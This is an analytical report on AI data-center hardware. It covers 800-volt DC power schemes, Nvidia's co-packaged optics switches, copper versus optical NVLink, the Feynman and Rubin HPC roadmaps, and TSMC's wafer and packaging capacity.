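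The better reasons to buy one early are that moving power supplies out of the compute rack makes room for batteries or a redundant power feed, and that operators can gain experience before Kyber arrives. Even a full 800-volt data center will keep an AC supply, because most cooling equipment, lighting and older servers still need it.

### The ±400-volt alternative

Google, Meta and Microsoft developed a different scheme through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-center hardware. Their specification, Diablo 400, uses one conductor at +400 volts, one at −400 volts and a third at the midpoint between them. The two outer conductors are 800 volts apart, so they carry the same current as in Nvidia's scheme. Each is no more than 400 volts from ground, so engineers can use the cheap and plentiful parts made for 400-volt electric cars.

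The disadvantage of ±400 volts is the third conductor, which adds copper and connectors throughout the building. Nvidia's scheme needs only two power conductors, and its converters don't have to balance two halves of the supply. Kumar, in *Nvidia racks using 800 V*, expects Nvidia's scheme to win because data-center companies will follow the demand for its racks. Kumar also says Google has hinted that ±400 volts is a transitional step.

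The two camps overlap. Diablo 400 allows a two-conductor 800-volt version, and Google and Microsoft are also working with Nvidia on an 800-volt standard through OCP. Nvidia says more than 80 companies are building products for that standard. Suppliers can support both voltages, as Delta does with a power system described in *Delta Electronics pushes 800V HVDC systems* (Tu, 2026). Building owners can't do this as easily, because the two schemes need different wiring and protection.

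### Has the Kyber delay moved the dates?

Equipment has begun to ship, but in small quantities. In August 2026, Delta said that its high-voltage DC systems had reached the shipment stage and that larger volumes would follow in 2027 (Tu, 2026, *Delta's move into HVDC signals a shift in AI data-center power*). The headline of Chen (2026), *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp*, puts production of Nvidia's version in early 2027, two quarters later than the white paper does. A possible explanation is that Delta's first shipments were for ±400-volt customers, since the industry calls both systems "high-voltage DC". TrendForce expects wide use of 800-volt power racks in 2028.

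In June 2026, about a month before it reported the Kyber delay, SemiAnalysis pushed its forecast for volume shipments of Nvidia's 800-volt design back to 2028 but kept the ±400-volt version on schedule for 2026, according to Coinlive. A summary by gmt8press (2026) adds that large cloud companies were questioning the 800-volt design. Because the June forecast and the Kyber report both come from SemiAnalysis, the forecast doesn't independently confirm that Kyber is late.

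If Kyber slips to 2028, demand for 800-volt power should be delayed too. In May 2025, Nvidia tied full-scale production of 800-volt data centers to Kyber's arrival in 2027. Rubin Ultra could probably manage without the new supply in Oberon racks. Half of Kyber's estimated 660 kilowatts is 330, which is exactly what current Oberon power equipment can deliver, and the reported two-die version of Rubin Ultra would presumably need less. The optional power racks for Vera Rubin and the ±400-volt systems don't depend on Kyber, so a delay should have little effect on them. A delay would also leave less time between the first large installations and the 2029 electrical code, so fewer sites would need special approval.

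## Where will light replace copper?

Large AI clusters already use light between racks and copper inside them. Nvidia's photonic switches keep that division but convert electrical signals to light beside the switch chip, which saves power. Using light for NVLink is harder. Nvidia plans to do so between racks with Rubin Ultra and Feynman, but copper will probably remain inside the rack through 2028.

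### Why faster signals travel less far

Copper weakens fast signals more than slow ones. At high frequencies, current flows only in a thin outer layer of the wire, which raises its resistance, and the insulation absorbs more of the signal. The loss in decibels (dB) is proportional to the wire's length, and every 10 dB of loss cuts the signal's power to a tenth.

Signal loss from the wire's resistance grows with the square root of the frequency, and loss from the insulation grows in direct proportion to it. Doubling a lane's speed therefore shortens the usable wire by about 30% to 50%, unless the receiver can read a weaker signal.

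*Inside optical and the battle for scale* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes copper as "running out of road". *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) puts copper's reach at about one meter, compared with one kilometer for light. Those slides come from Lightmatter, which sells optical links, but Nvidia's own rack suggests a similar limit. Nvidia says the 5,000 NVLink cables in a Vera Rubin rack have a total length of just over two miles, which works out to an average of about 65 centimeters per cable.

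### What a plug-in module does

Older data centers could put a network switch in every rack and connect the servers to it with copper. AI clusters place these switches at the end of the row instead, according to Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, so the links from servers to switches need light, as do the links between switches. In *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*, Shainer (2025) estimates that optical modules use 40 megawatts in a data center with 100,000 AI servers, compared with 2.3 megawatts in a traditional cloud data center with the same number of servers.

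A plug-in module fits into a slot on the front of the switch. To reach it, a signal from the switch chip has to cross a circuit board and pass through a connector. At 200 gigabits per second, the signal can lose 22 dB on the way, which leaves 0.6% of its power. A signal processor in the module restores the signal, and a laser and a modulator then turn it into light. For incoming data, a detector turns the light back into current. Nvidia says this often takes 30 watts per module.

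Co-packaged optics (CPO) shortens the electrical path to a few millimeters or less. The loss falls to about 4 dB, which leaves 40% of the power, and the signal processor is no longer needed. Nvidia describes this as "63x better signal integrity". That number is the 18 dB reduction in loss written as a ratio, and it does not mean 63 times fewer errors.

### From laser to detector

| Part | Location | Function |
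|---|---|---|
| Laser | Removable module on the front of the switch | Produces a steady beam that carries no data |
| Ring modulator | Optical engine, beside the switch chip | Writes the data onto the beam |
| Fiber | From the engine to another switch or a server | Carries the light |
| Detector | Optical engine or plug-in module at the far end | Turns the light back into current |

The optical engine has two stacked chips, one that guides light and one that controls it electrically. The modulator is a microscopic ring next to the channel that carries the beam. When the ring's size matches the wavelength of the light, it draws light out of the channel. A small voltage weakens the match and lets more light through, so rapid changes in voltage cause rapid changes in the beam's brightness.

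Ring modulators are small, but temperature shifts the wavelength they respond to, so the engine has to compensate for heat from the switch chip. The laser sits farther from the chip because heat shortens its life and technicians need to be able to replace it. Each laser supplies four lanes, compared with one in a plug-in module, so a 1.6-terabit link needs two lasers instead of eight.

### Nvidia's photonic switches

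Nvidia announced two switch families in March 2025, Quantum-X for InfiniBand and Spectrum-X for Ethernet. The table combines specifications from Nvidia, Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* and 张's *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！* Lambda is a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs.

| | Quantum-X Q3450-LD | Spectrum-X SN6810 | Spectrum-X SN6800 |
|---|---|---|---|
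| Ports at 800 Gb/s | 144 | 128 | 512 |
| Total bandwidth | 115.2 Tb/s | 102.4 Tb/s | 409.6 Tb/s |
| Height | 4 rack units | 2 rack units | 5 rack units |
| Cooling | Liquid | Liquid | Liquid |
| Availability planned in August 2025 | Early 2026 | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
| Status, December 2026 | In use at Lambda | In production | In production |

The SN6800 contains four switch chips of the kind used in the SN6810. Fibers inside the box spread each connection across all four, which lets operators build larger clusters without adding another level of switches.

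### What the switches save

Nvidia has raised its main claims since the launch.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power efficiency of the optics | 3.5 times | 5 times | Plug-in modules |
| Reliability | 10 times | 15 times | Plug-in modules |
| Time without brief link failures | – | 5 times | Off-the-shelf Ethernet |

The last row does not show the effect of the optics alone, because Spectrum-X also routes traffic and handles congestion differently from ordinary Ethernet.

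For power, Nvidia now lists 25 watts per port with plug-in modules and 5 watts with CPO. These are 1.6-terabit ports, and one is enough for a Rubin GPU's main network connection. In a network with two levels of switches, each GPU needs about three switch ports: one facing the GPU, one leading to the second level and one on the second-level switch. For 100,000 GPUs, the saving is:

100,000 GPUs × 3 ports × 20 watts = 6 megawatts

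CPO cuts the power for optics from 10 megawatts to 4, a factor of 2.5 instead of 5, because the GPU's end of the link still has a plug-in module. At 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, the whole site uses 250 megawatts, so the 6 megawatts saved are 2.4% of its power, enough for about 2,400 more GPUs.

Lambda says a whole Quantum-X switch uses 3.95 kilowatts and a standard one uses 7. The saving is only 44% because the switch chip needs power with either kind of optics. A cluster of 10,368 GPUs needs 216 switches, so it would save 658 kilowatts, or 64 watts per GPU. This is close to the 60 watts calculated above, although Lambda's GPUs have half the network bandwidth.

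Two levels of 144-port switches can connect at most 10,368 GPUs (144 × 144 ÷ 2). A larger cluster needs a third level and five switch ports per GPU, which raises the saving to 106 watts per GPU in Lambda's example with 41,472 GPUs.

Lambda equates the 658 kilowatts with 470 extra GPUs, but it counts only the 1,400 watts that each GPU itself uses. A GB300 rack draws about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU in total, so the real number is closer to 315, not counting cooling.

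### Are they more reliable?

Reliability may matter more than power, because one broken link can stall a training job on thousands of GPUs. Lambda estimates that a data center with 128,000 GPUs needs about 655,000 plug-in modules for its switches. Even if each module failed once in 500 years on average, the site would have a failure every seven hours. If the modules were 10 times as reliable, it would have a failure about every three days.

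The best field evidence comes from Lambda's site in Quebec, where photonic InfiniBand switches connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the companies call the site the first large deployment of the technology for production AI work.

According to EconoTimes' *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (2026), network delays fell by about 4% in a rack-scale test and by up to 10% at a larger scale, with no loss of throughput. The optical parts had a median temperature of 36°C, compared with 51°C for plug-in modules. Cooler parts usually last longer, but the lower temperature is only indirect evidence of reliability. Nvidia did not say how long the tests ran or give the absolute delays, and it reported its fifteenfold reliability figure separately from Lambda's results.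 Confirming that figure will require counting failures over many months.

One common objection to CPO is that it is harder to repair. A technician can swap a failed plug-in module in minutes, and only the links that use it go down. In the photonic switch, everything in the optical path except the lasers is inside a sealed package, so a failed engine could mean replacing the whole 144-port switch.

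Nvidia replies that the engines fail much less often than plug-in modules and that technicians can still replace the lasers. It also expects fewer servicing accidents, because technicians have fewer parts to handle. That seems reasonable, but each of the 18 laser modules supplies eight ports, so the complete failure of one would affect more links than the failure of a plug-in module.

Yield is a bigger problem for now. Morgan Stanley estimates that 50% to 60% of the stacked optical chips work and that later assembly succeeds 20% to 50% of the time, according to *回应SemiAnalysis？英伟达贴出首批CPO交换机部署视频* (2026). If an SN6810 has 64 engines of 1.6 terabits each, a 99% chance of attaching each one correctly would leave 53% of the packages working, and a 98% chance would leave 27%. Morgan Stanley's range for assembly is therefore plausible even if each step rarely fails.

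Nvidia says it tests every engine before attaching it and achieves a "guaranteed 100% yield", which can only mean that it attaches no engine that has failed a test. The rejected engines still cost money, and an engine that passes can still break during or after soldering. But Nvidia has made assembly easier by choosing engines that withstand standard soldering and having machines attach the fibers last.

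CPO also gives customers less choice of supplier. Many companies sell plug-in modules that fit the same slot, so a buyer can change suppliers or mix them. With CPO, the optics come with the switch. Nvidia names five manufacturing partners, which StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* treats as a sign of maturity. Each partner handles a different stage, so a buyer can't choose between them. TSMC makes the optical chips, for example, and Foxconn assembles the switches.

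Customers have other options. Nvidia still uses plug-in modules elsewhere in the Vera Rubin platform, and Broadcom sells its own co-packaged optics (CPO) switch in limited numbers. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026) presents denser plug-in modules as another way to address heat and reliability. Plug-in modules would be easier to replace and could come from several suppliers, so CPO has to remain clearly more power-efficient or reliable to justify the loss of choice.

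### Have the switches shipped in volume?

Nvidia has shipped both families, but public evidence does not yet show large volumes. Quantum-X seems to have missed its early 2026 date, since Lambda still described its switches as engineering samples in June. By July, Nvidia had begun sending Spectrum-X switches to selected partners, according to TrendForce's analysis in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. TrendForce named engine yields, silicon photonics capacity and advanced packaging as possible limits. In August, Nvidia announced full production of Spectrum-X and listed CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle among the early adopters.

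Foxconn expected to ship 10,000 CPO switches in 2026, according to a May headline. If all of them were SN6810s, they could connect about 210,000 Rubin GPUs, roughly three months of output at 1,000 racks a month. SemiAnalysis lowered its shipment forecast in June. Lambda's cluster shows that the product works in regular use, but it needs only about 216 switches, too few to show which forecast is closer.

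Morgan Stanley expects the industry to ship 6 to 7 million optical engines in 2027, far below the 20 to 30 million that investors had expected. Even 6 million could be enough for Nvidia's scale-out networks. At three 1.6-terabit engines per GPU, they would serve 2 million GPUs, more than twice the number in a year's output of Vera Rubin racks at 1,000 a month. Competitors will take some of the engines, but a shortage would matter much more for NVLink than for scale-out networks.

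### Light between NVLink racks

Madhavan calculates that GPU computing speed grew 2,358-fold over ten years while NVLink bandwidth grew 22-fold. The move to smaller number formats probably accounts for part of the first figure, but bandwidth has clearly grown more slowly than computing speed. Larger NVLink domains also have to extend beyond the rack, which is too far for copper links.

NVLink carries far more data than the scale-out network. The announced Rubin Ultra package sends 14.4 terabits per second over NVLink, nine times as much as a 1.6-terabit port can carry. For every GPU to use its full NVLink bandwidth between racks, each would need nine optical links and 18 optical engines, one at each end of every link.

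| For a 576-GPU NVLink domain | Per GPU | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Optical engines (1.6 Tb/s each) | 18 | 10,368 |
| Power with plug-in modules | 450 W | 259 kW |
| Power with CPO | 90 W | 52 kW |

Signals in copper cables don't have to be converted to light, so copper avoids this power use. CPO makes optical NVLink much more practical, but an NVLink domain would need six times as many optical engines per GPU as a scale-out network does. At that rate, 6 million engines would serve only about 330,000 GPUs.

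In Nvidia's eight-rack NVL576, copper would connect the GPUs in each rack to NVLink switches, and optical links would connect the racks through a second layer of switches. Messages between racks would probably pass through three switches instead of one, which adds some delay.

SemiAnalysis expects NVL576 to be delayed or ship in low volume because of problems with co-packaged optics (CPO). According to 龙, SemiAnalysis doesn't expect NVLink switches with CPO to be ready until Feynman. Nvidia's working prototype is little evidence that suppliers can produce 10,000 good optical engines for every system. Few customers are likely to use NVL576 in 2027.

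### Will Feynman still use copper?

Nvidia has given different accounts of whether optical links will replace copper inside the Kyber racks of NVL1152, the eight-rack Feynman system. According to Patel and colleagues, Huang told financial analysts in March 2026 that NVL1152 would be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics). Nvidia's technical blog mentions optical links only for "rack-to-rack scale-up", and its keynote summary says that Kyber will support "both copper and co-packaged optics scale-up".

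The statements are compatible if "all CPO" means every NVLink switch in the system has optics for its links to other racks. Nvidia could also have been describing two products, with copper in a single rack and light throughout the larger system. If Huang meant that light would replace copper all the way to the GPU, the technical blog describes a different design.

The argument for using light inside the rack is that copper lanes are becoming hard to speed up. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia has not managed to double their speed again, to 448 gigabits per second in one direction. Without faster lanes, a GPU needs more of them to gain bandwidth, and space along the edge of the chip is limited. An optical engine in the GPU package would need only a very short electrical connection. It would also avoid Kyber's copper midplane, which has proved hard to make.

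But assembly mistakes would cost more on a GPU package than on a switch. If a Feynman GPU needed nine optical engines and each had a 99% chance of working after assembly, about 9% of the packages would have at least one faulty engine. Each faulty package could waste several large dies and their HBM. Later failures would be expensive too, because a broken engine could take a working GPU out of service.

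Patel and colleagues therefore expect copper between the GPUs and the switches and light only between racks, though they warn that the plan could change. The Next Platform points out that putting CPO on the switches does not require putting it on the GPUs, and sums up the usual rule as "Copper when you can, optics when you must". Keeping copper between the GPUs and the switches looks more likely for 2028, given the yields Morgan Stanley reports for the simpler job of attaching optics to switches. Patel and colleagues also expect all-copper Feynman systems with 72 and 144 GPUs, so a delay to optical NVLink need not delay the GPU.

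## What is known about Feynman?

Feynman is the GPU generation that Nvidia plans to release in 2028. Nvidia has named the platform's main chips, and its roadmap shows the GPU with stacked dies and custom HBM. The company has not published figures for performance, memory or power. Most of the other details come from supply-chain reports, and some are guesses.

| | Stated by Nvidia | Reported or expected by analysts | Guess or rumor |
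|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | New architecture, stacked dies | TSMC's A16 process, hybrid bonding, larger packages | Wafers and packaging from Intel |
| Memory | Custom HBM | – | Based on HBM4E, more than 1 TB per package |
| CPU | Rosa, with Rigel cores | TSMC's 2-nanometer or A16 process | A new design team |
| LPU | LP40, with FP4 and NVLink | Production moves from Samsung to TSMC | – |
| Links between GPUs | NVLink 8, over copper and light | Copper inside the rack | – |
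| Other chips | BlueField-5, ConnectX-10, a new Spectrum-X switch | – | – |

### The other chips in the platform

Rosa will replace the Vera CPU. Nvidia says the name honors Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray work revealed the structure of DNA. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Rosa CPU To Feature Rigel "Arm v9.2" Cores*, says it honors the physicist Rosalyn Sussman Yalow. The confusion may come from Huang's speech, since Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying the name was short for "Rosalyn".

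In July 2026, Nvidia described Rigel, the core of its Rosa CPU. Rigel should be faster than Vera's Olympus core in the same area of silicon, with a larger cache and better handling of instructions and memory. Nvidia has not said how many cores Rosa will have, so the speed of the whole CPU is unknown. Tom's Hardware calculates that Nvidia has cut the time between CPU designs from four years to two, and guesses that the company added a second design team.

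The LP40 will be the first Groq chip to use NVLink. Today's LPX racks exchange data with GPUs over Ethernet, which makes it hard to split every layer of a model between LPUs and GPUs. A faster link should make this split more practical, but Nvidia has not said how fast the LP40's NVLink connection will be or how many LPUs and GPUs can share an NVLink domain.

### How good is the evidence for the rest?

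The report that Feynman will use TSMC's A16 process is plausible but secondhand. 凤凰网's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026) relays an August DigiTimes article, whose industry sources expect Nvidia to use A16, an improved version of TSMC's 2-nanometer process, and SoIC, TSMC's technology for stacking dies. *NVIDIA Rosa CPUs Reportedly Utilize TSMC's 2nm or A16* (Mujtaba, 2026) covers a similar report about the Rosa CPU. Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer for advanced processes, so the choice would be unsurprising if A16 is ready in time and in sufficient quantity.

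*NVIDIA's Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo also expects Feynman to use CoPoS, a new TSMC packaging process. CoPoS should allow larger packages than CoWoS, the process TSMC now uses to join GPU dies and HBM. But Kuo doesn't expect CoPoS production to begin until 2028, the year Feynman is due. That would leave little time to fix problems, so Nvidia might start with CoWoS or release the first Feynman GPUs late in the year.

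The evidence for Intel is much weaker. *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) relies on an anonymous X account that called its source "bulletproof". Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told analysts in July that the company was spending more on factories and packaging because of customer agreements, but did not name the customers. Nvidia and Intel do work together, including on a custom Intel CPU with NVLink. The rumor is compatible with the TSMC reports, since Intel could make a less demanding die or package some of the GPUs. Even so, one anonymous account is not enough evidence to include Intel in a supply forecast.

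### What stacking gains

Until now, Nvidia has added silicon by placing full-size dies side by side. Stacking dies adds silicon without widening the package. Two full-size dies have a total area of 1,716 square millimeters but take up only 858 when stacked.

Stacking shortens the wires between dies more than any others. A full-size die measures about 26 by 33 millimeters, so a signal between the centers of two neighboring dies must travel at least 26 millimeters. If one die is on top of the other, their centers can be less than 0.1 millimeters apart. Doubling a wire's length roughly doubles the energy it uses per bit, so shorter connections save power as well as time.

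Stacking can also shorten wires within a design that would fit on one die. Wires on a chip run at right angles, so the longest direct route across a full-size die is 26 + 33 = 59 millimeters. If engineers divided the same circuits between two half-size dies and stacked them, the longest route would be 26 + 16.5 = 42.5 millimeters, which is 28% shorter.

Side-by-side dies can connect only near their shared edge, whereas stacked dies can connect across their whole surface. Hybrid bonding, the technique behind SoIC, joins copper pads on the two dies directly instead of using solder bumps. A square millimeter has room for 625 connections with solder bumps 40 micrometers apart, or about 12,300 with copper pads 9 micrometers apart. Each connection can therefore run more slowly and use less power while total bandwidth still rises.

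Nvidia has not said which circuits it will stack. It could put arithmetic circuits on both levels, or put them on top of a die that holds on-chip memory (SRAM) and links to other chips, as AMD has done since the MI300X. Groq's LP30 fits 500 megabytes of SRAM on a nearly full-size die, so a layer with the same density would add about half a gigabyte under each GPU die. That is far less than HBM holds, but the GPU could read it much faster.

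### What stacking costs

Heat is the main difficulty, because a stack produces the heat of two dies but has only one top surface to cool. For a sense of scale, suppose a package produces 2,300 watts, Rubin's reported maximum, and all of this heat leaves through its two large dies. Suppose also that each watt per square millimeter raises the dies' temperature 20°C above that of the cooling liquid, which enters at 45°C, the maximum for Vera Rubin.

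| | Two dies side by side | The same dies in one stack |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled area | 1,716 mm² | 858 mm² |
| Heat per mm² | 1.3 W | 2.7 W |
| Chip temperature | 72°C | 99°C |

To bring the stack back to 72°C, the liquid would have to enter at about 18°C, and many sites would need chillers again. Nvidia could instead improve the cooling hardware or run the chips more slowly. The example exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the HBM produces part of the 2,300 watts.

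The lower die would be hotter than the table suggests, because its heat has to pass through the bond and the upper die's wiring. The insulation around those wires conducts heat only about a hundredth as well as silicon. This is a good reason to put the hot arithmetic circuits on top and cooler ones, such as memory, underneath. But power for the arithmetic circuits then has to pass up through the lower die, and the vertical wires that carry it take up some of that die's area.

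A16 could make cooling harder still. In most chips, the wires for power and signals share the layers above the transistors. A16 moves the power wires to the back of the die, which leaves more room for signals and delivers power with less loss. This requires removing most of the silicon behind the transistors. That silicon normally spreads heat away from the busiest circuits, so hot spots are likely to get worse.

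Stacking also affects yield. With SoIC, TSMC can either bond two whole wafers and then cut them up, or place individual dies on a wafer. If 70% of the dies on each wafer worked and the faults were random, only 49% of the pairs made by bonding whole wafers would work. Placing dies one at a time is slower, but TSMC can test them first and avoid putting a good die on a bad one. Neither method reduces the amount of silicon Nvidia has to buy, since a two-level GPU still needs two dies.

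### What custom HBM changes

For standard HBM, JEDEC specifies how the base die at the bottom of each stack connects to the GPU, so a chip designer can use stacks from different suppliers. The memory controller, which decides the order of reads and writes, is on the GPU.

With a custom base die, Nvidia could move the memory controller off the GPU and into the memory stack, which would free area on the GPU for arithmetic or cache. The base die could also connect to the GPU through fewer, faster data lines. Rubin's eight stacks have 16,384 data lines, each running at 9.4 gigabits per second. At 32 gigabits per second, about 4,800 lines could carry the same data, which would free space along the crowded edge of the GPU. Nvidia might also add circuits to the base die that do simple calculations, so that less data has to travel to the GPU.

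Nvidia has not said which of these changes it will make. Its NVHBM design is supposed to deliver 30% more bandwidth and use 15% less power, but Feynman may not use that version. The power claim is also ambiguous. If a whole stack uses 15% less power while moving 30% more data, each bit takes about 35% less energy. If the 15% saving is per bit, a stack running at full speed would use about 10% more power than before.

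The memory dies store the data, so a custom base die beneath them does not add capacity. Tom's Hardware's guess of more than a terabyte per package therefore depends on how many memory dies Nvidia can get. With 32-gigabit dies, a terabyte takes sixteen 16-die stacks, while Nvidia is reportedly moving toward eight-die stacks for Rubin Ultra. Feynman's memory could be faster than Rubin Ultra's without being larger.

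The disadvantages are heat and less flexible supply. Extra circuits in the base die would warm the DRAM above them, and DRAM loses its stored charge faster when it is hot. Memory makers could not easily sell Nvidia's custom stacks to AMD or Google if Nvidia reduced an order, so they would probably want firmer commitments from Nvidia. But Nvidia could put memory dies from several suppliers on the same base die, which would make the suppliers' stacks more alike.

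### What nobody can calculate yet

Nvidia has announced only one measure of a Feynman system's size, the number of GPU packages, which is 144 in a Kyber rack and 1,152 in the eight-rack NVL1152. It has not announced the speed of each package, which forecasters need to calculate a rack's computing speed, or the memory bandwidth, which they need to estimate how fast the GPU will generate tokens. Without the GPU's power, they cannot work out how many GPUs a one-gigawatt site could hold or how many tokens it would produce per megawatt. Demand for wafers is also uncertain because Nvidia has not announced the number of dies per package.

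Extrapolating from Rubin Ultra does not help much in estimating Feynman's performance. Huang estimates that each generation's extra transistors give a 1.5-fold gain. Applied to the announced four-die Rubin Ultra, that gives 150 petaflops per Feynman package and 21.6 exaflops per Kyber rack. If Rubin Ultra ships with two dies instead, the figures halve to 75 petaflops and 10.8 exaflops. Neither estimate includes gains from stacking or a new number format.

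Nvidia first gave detailed figures for the Vera Rubin rack in March 2025, about a year and a half before the first sales. If Feynman follows a similar schedule, Nvidia could release its figures at the March 2027 conference. They would still be provisional, since Nvidia changed Rubin's memory bandwidth several times after announcing it.

### Rubin HPC

Besides Feynman, Nvidia will release another new data-center GPU in 2028, Rubin HPC (high-performance computing). Nvidia previewed the chip, which is for scientific simulation and data analysis, on November 16, 2026, at the SC26 supercomputing conference. Despite its release date, Rubin HPC belongs to the Vera Rubin platform.

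Rubin HPC will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the general-purpose arithmetic units in Nvidia's GPUs. TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) compares this with 28,672 in the current Rubin, an increase of at least 74%. AI models depend more on tensor cores, separate units that multiply blocks of numbers, so the increase does not imply 74% more AI performance.

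The chip's layout is unclear. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, infers that it has four dies. Four Rubin dies would have 57,344 CUDA cores, which fits the announcement. But HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reports eight places for HBM stacks, the same number as in the two-die Rubin, and TechSpot notes that Nvidia's picture does not seem to show several dies. Nvidia could also have fitted more CUDA cores on each die by removing some tensor cores.

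Nvidia's other main feature is "sparse data acceleration", hardware in Rubin HPC that speeds up picking out a few scattered values from a very large dataset. Many simulations do this repeatedly. If memory delivers 32 bytes at a time and the program needs only one 8-byte number, three quarters of the bandwidth is wasted. This feature is separate from the sparsity behind Rubin's headline FP4 figure.

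*NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026) quotes Nvidia's claim of "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell", which doesn't specify a workload or number format. According to *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026), Nvidia has not disclosed the chip's memory, power, price or performance in FP64, the 64-bit format that many simulations need for accuracy. TechSpot reports that AMD was promoting much stronger FP64 performance at the same conference, so buyers cannot yet tell whether Rubin HPC is competitive.

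### What a second line means for the roadmap

In June 2026, Nvidia was still presenting the ordinary Vera Rubin as a single platform for both simulation and AI. The separate Rubin HPC chip suggests that the two uses increasingly need different hardware. AI gains most from 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which does little for a climate model that needs 64-bit numbers. With Rubin HPC available for science, Nvidia could give less of Feynman's chip area to 64-bit arithmetic, though it has not said that it will.

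Nvidia also expects AI to increase demand for simulation. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Buck's argument that agents will use simulations to test their ideas and choose what to try next. For example, an agent might propose thousands of new materials, and each would need to be simulated before anyone made it in a laboratory. If this happens on a large scale, Nvidia could sell Rubin HPC to AI companies as well as supercomputing centers.

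Because of the second line, Nvidia will still be making Rubin-family chips alongside Feynman in 2028. Rubin HPC will use some of the dies and HBM that could have gone into AI chips. Its share will probably be small at first, but it will make total GPU shipments a less exact guide to AI compute.

Nvidia may also change its mind, as it apparently did with Rubin CPX. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia confirmed CPX's cancellation when it announced Rubin HPC. Nvidia announced CPX a little over a year before its planned release, and Rubin HPC's release is at least that far away.

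## How many of these chips can TSMC make?

TSMC does not publish how many chips it makes for Nvidia. Outside estimates suggest that Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging lines in 2027 could produce roughly 8 to 12 million Rubin-sized packages, if Nvidia also gets enough wafers and HBM. TSMC says packaging limits its customers' growth. In 2027 wafers may become the limit instead, because packaging lines take less time to add than wafer factories.

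### Wafers

TSMC makes Rubin's large dies on 300-millimeter silicon wafers, using its 3-nanometer process, N3. Blackwell's large dies use the older 5-nanometer family, so the switch to Rubin moves much of Nvidia's demand onto N3, which was already in short supply.

TSMC does not give its N3 capacity in wafers, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call published by 张, gives third-quarter revenue as $46.7 billion and N3's share of wafer revenue as 33%. If we assume that wafers made up 85% of total revenue and that each N3 wafer sold for $20,000 to $25,000, TSMC sold about 175,000 to 220,000 N3 wafers a month.

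Nvidia and Apple take most of TSMC's advanced capacity, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, has recently obtained more N3 capacity. TrendForce notes that N3 is also used for phone and car chips and for the base dies of some HBM stacks, so the memory for Nvidia's GPUs may compete with the GPUs themselves for wafers. AI agents have increased demand for CPUs, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that the company was working with customers to balance wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other AI chips.

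TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for N3, and in October it gave these dates for new factories:

| New N3 factory | Volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

A new factory takes time to reach full output, so the first two will probably add more wafers in 2028 than in 2027. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer equipment in Taiwan to N3. That should be quicker, and it may get easier as Nvidia's orders for Blackwell decline.

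TSMC makes its own estimate of demand instead of adding up what customers ask for, and it checks whether data centers are ready for the chips. Each customer may sincerely expect to win a large share of the market, but they cannot all be right. As Wei told analysts in July, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC is cautious because it would bear the cost of empty factories if demand fell, and this caution causes some of the shortage.

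### Testing and packaging

Before a finished wafer is cut up, machines test each die by pressing fine needles onto its contacts. Nvidia may still be able to sell a die with a few defects by switching off the faulty blocks. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes the share of Rubin dies that pass.

The good dies go to CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC places the GPU dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. It makes the interposers on wafers, cuts them apart after attaching the dies and memory, and mounts each one on a substrate. The industry therefore measures CoWoS capacity in wafers, though the GPU circuits themselves are made on different wafers.

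The next table gives equipment makers' July 2026 estimates of monthly CoWoS capacity, as reported in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). TSMC has not confirmed them.

| | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 30,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 |
| End of 2026 | Over 130,000, up from a planned 110,000 |
| 2027, low target | About 200,000 |
| End of 2027, optimistic | 240,000 to 260,000 |

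AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) also gives 260,000 wafers a month, but for 2028. The later date is plausible. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that TSMC was still dividing its orders for packaging machines among suppliers in July, and that the machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive. Machines ordered that month would not arrive until about February to April 2027, and TSMC would still have to install them.

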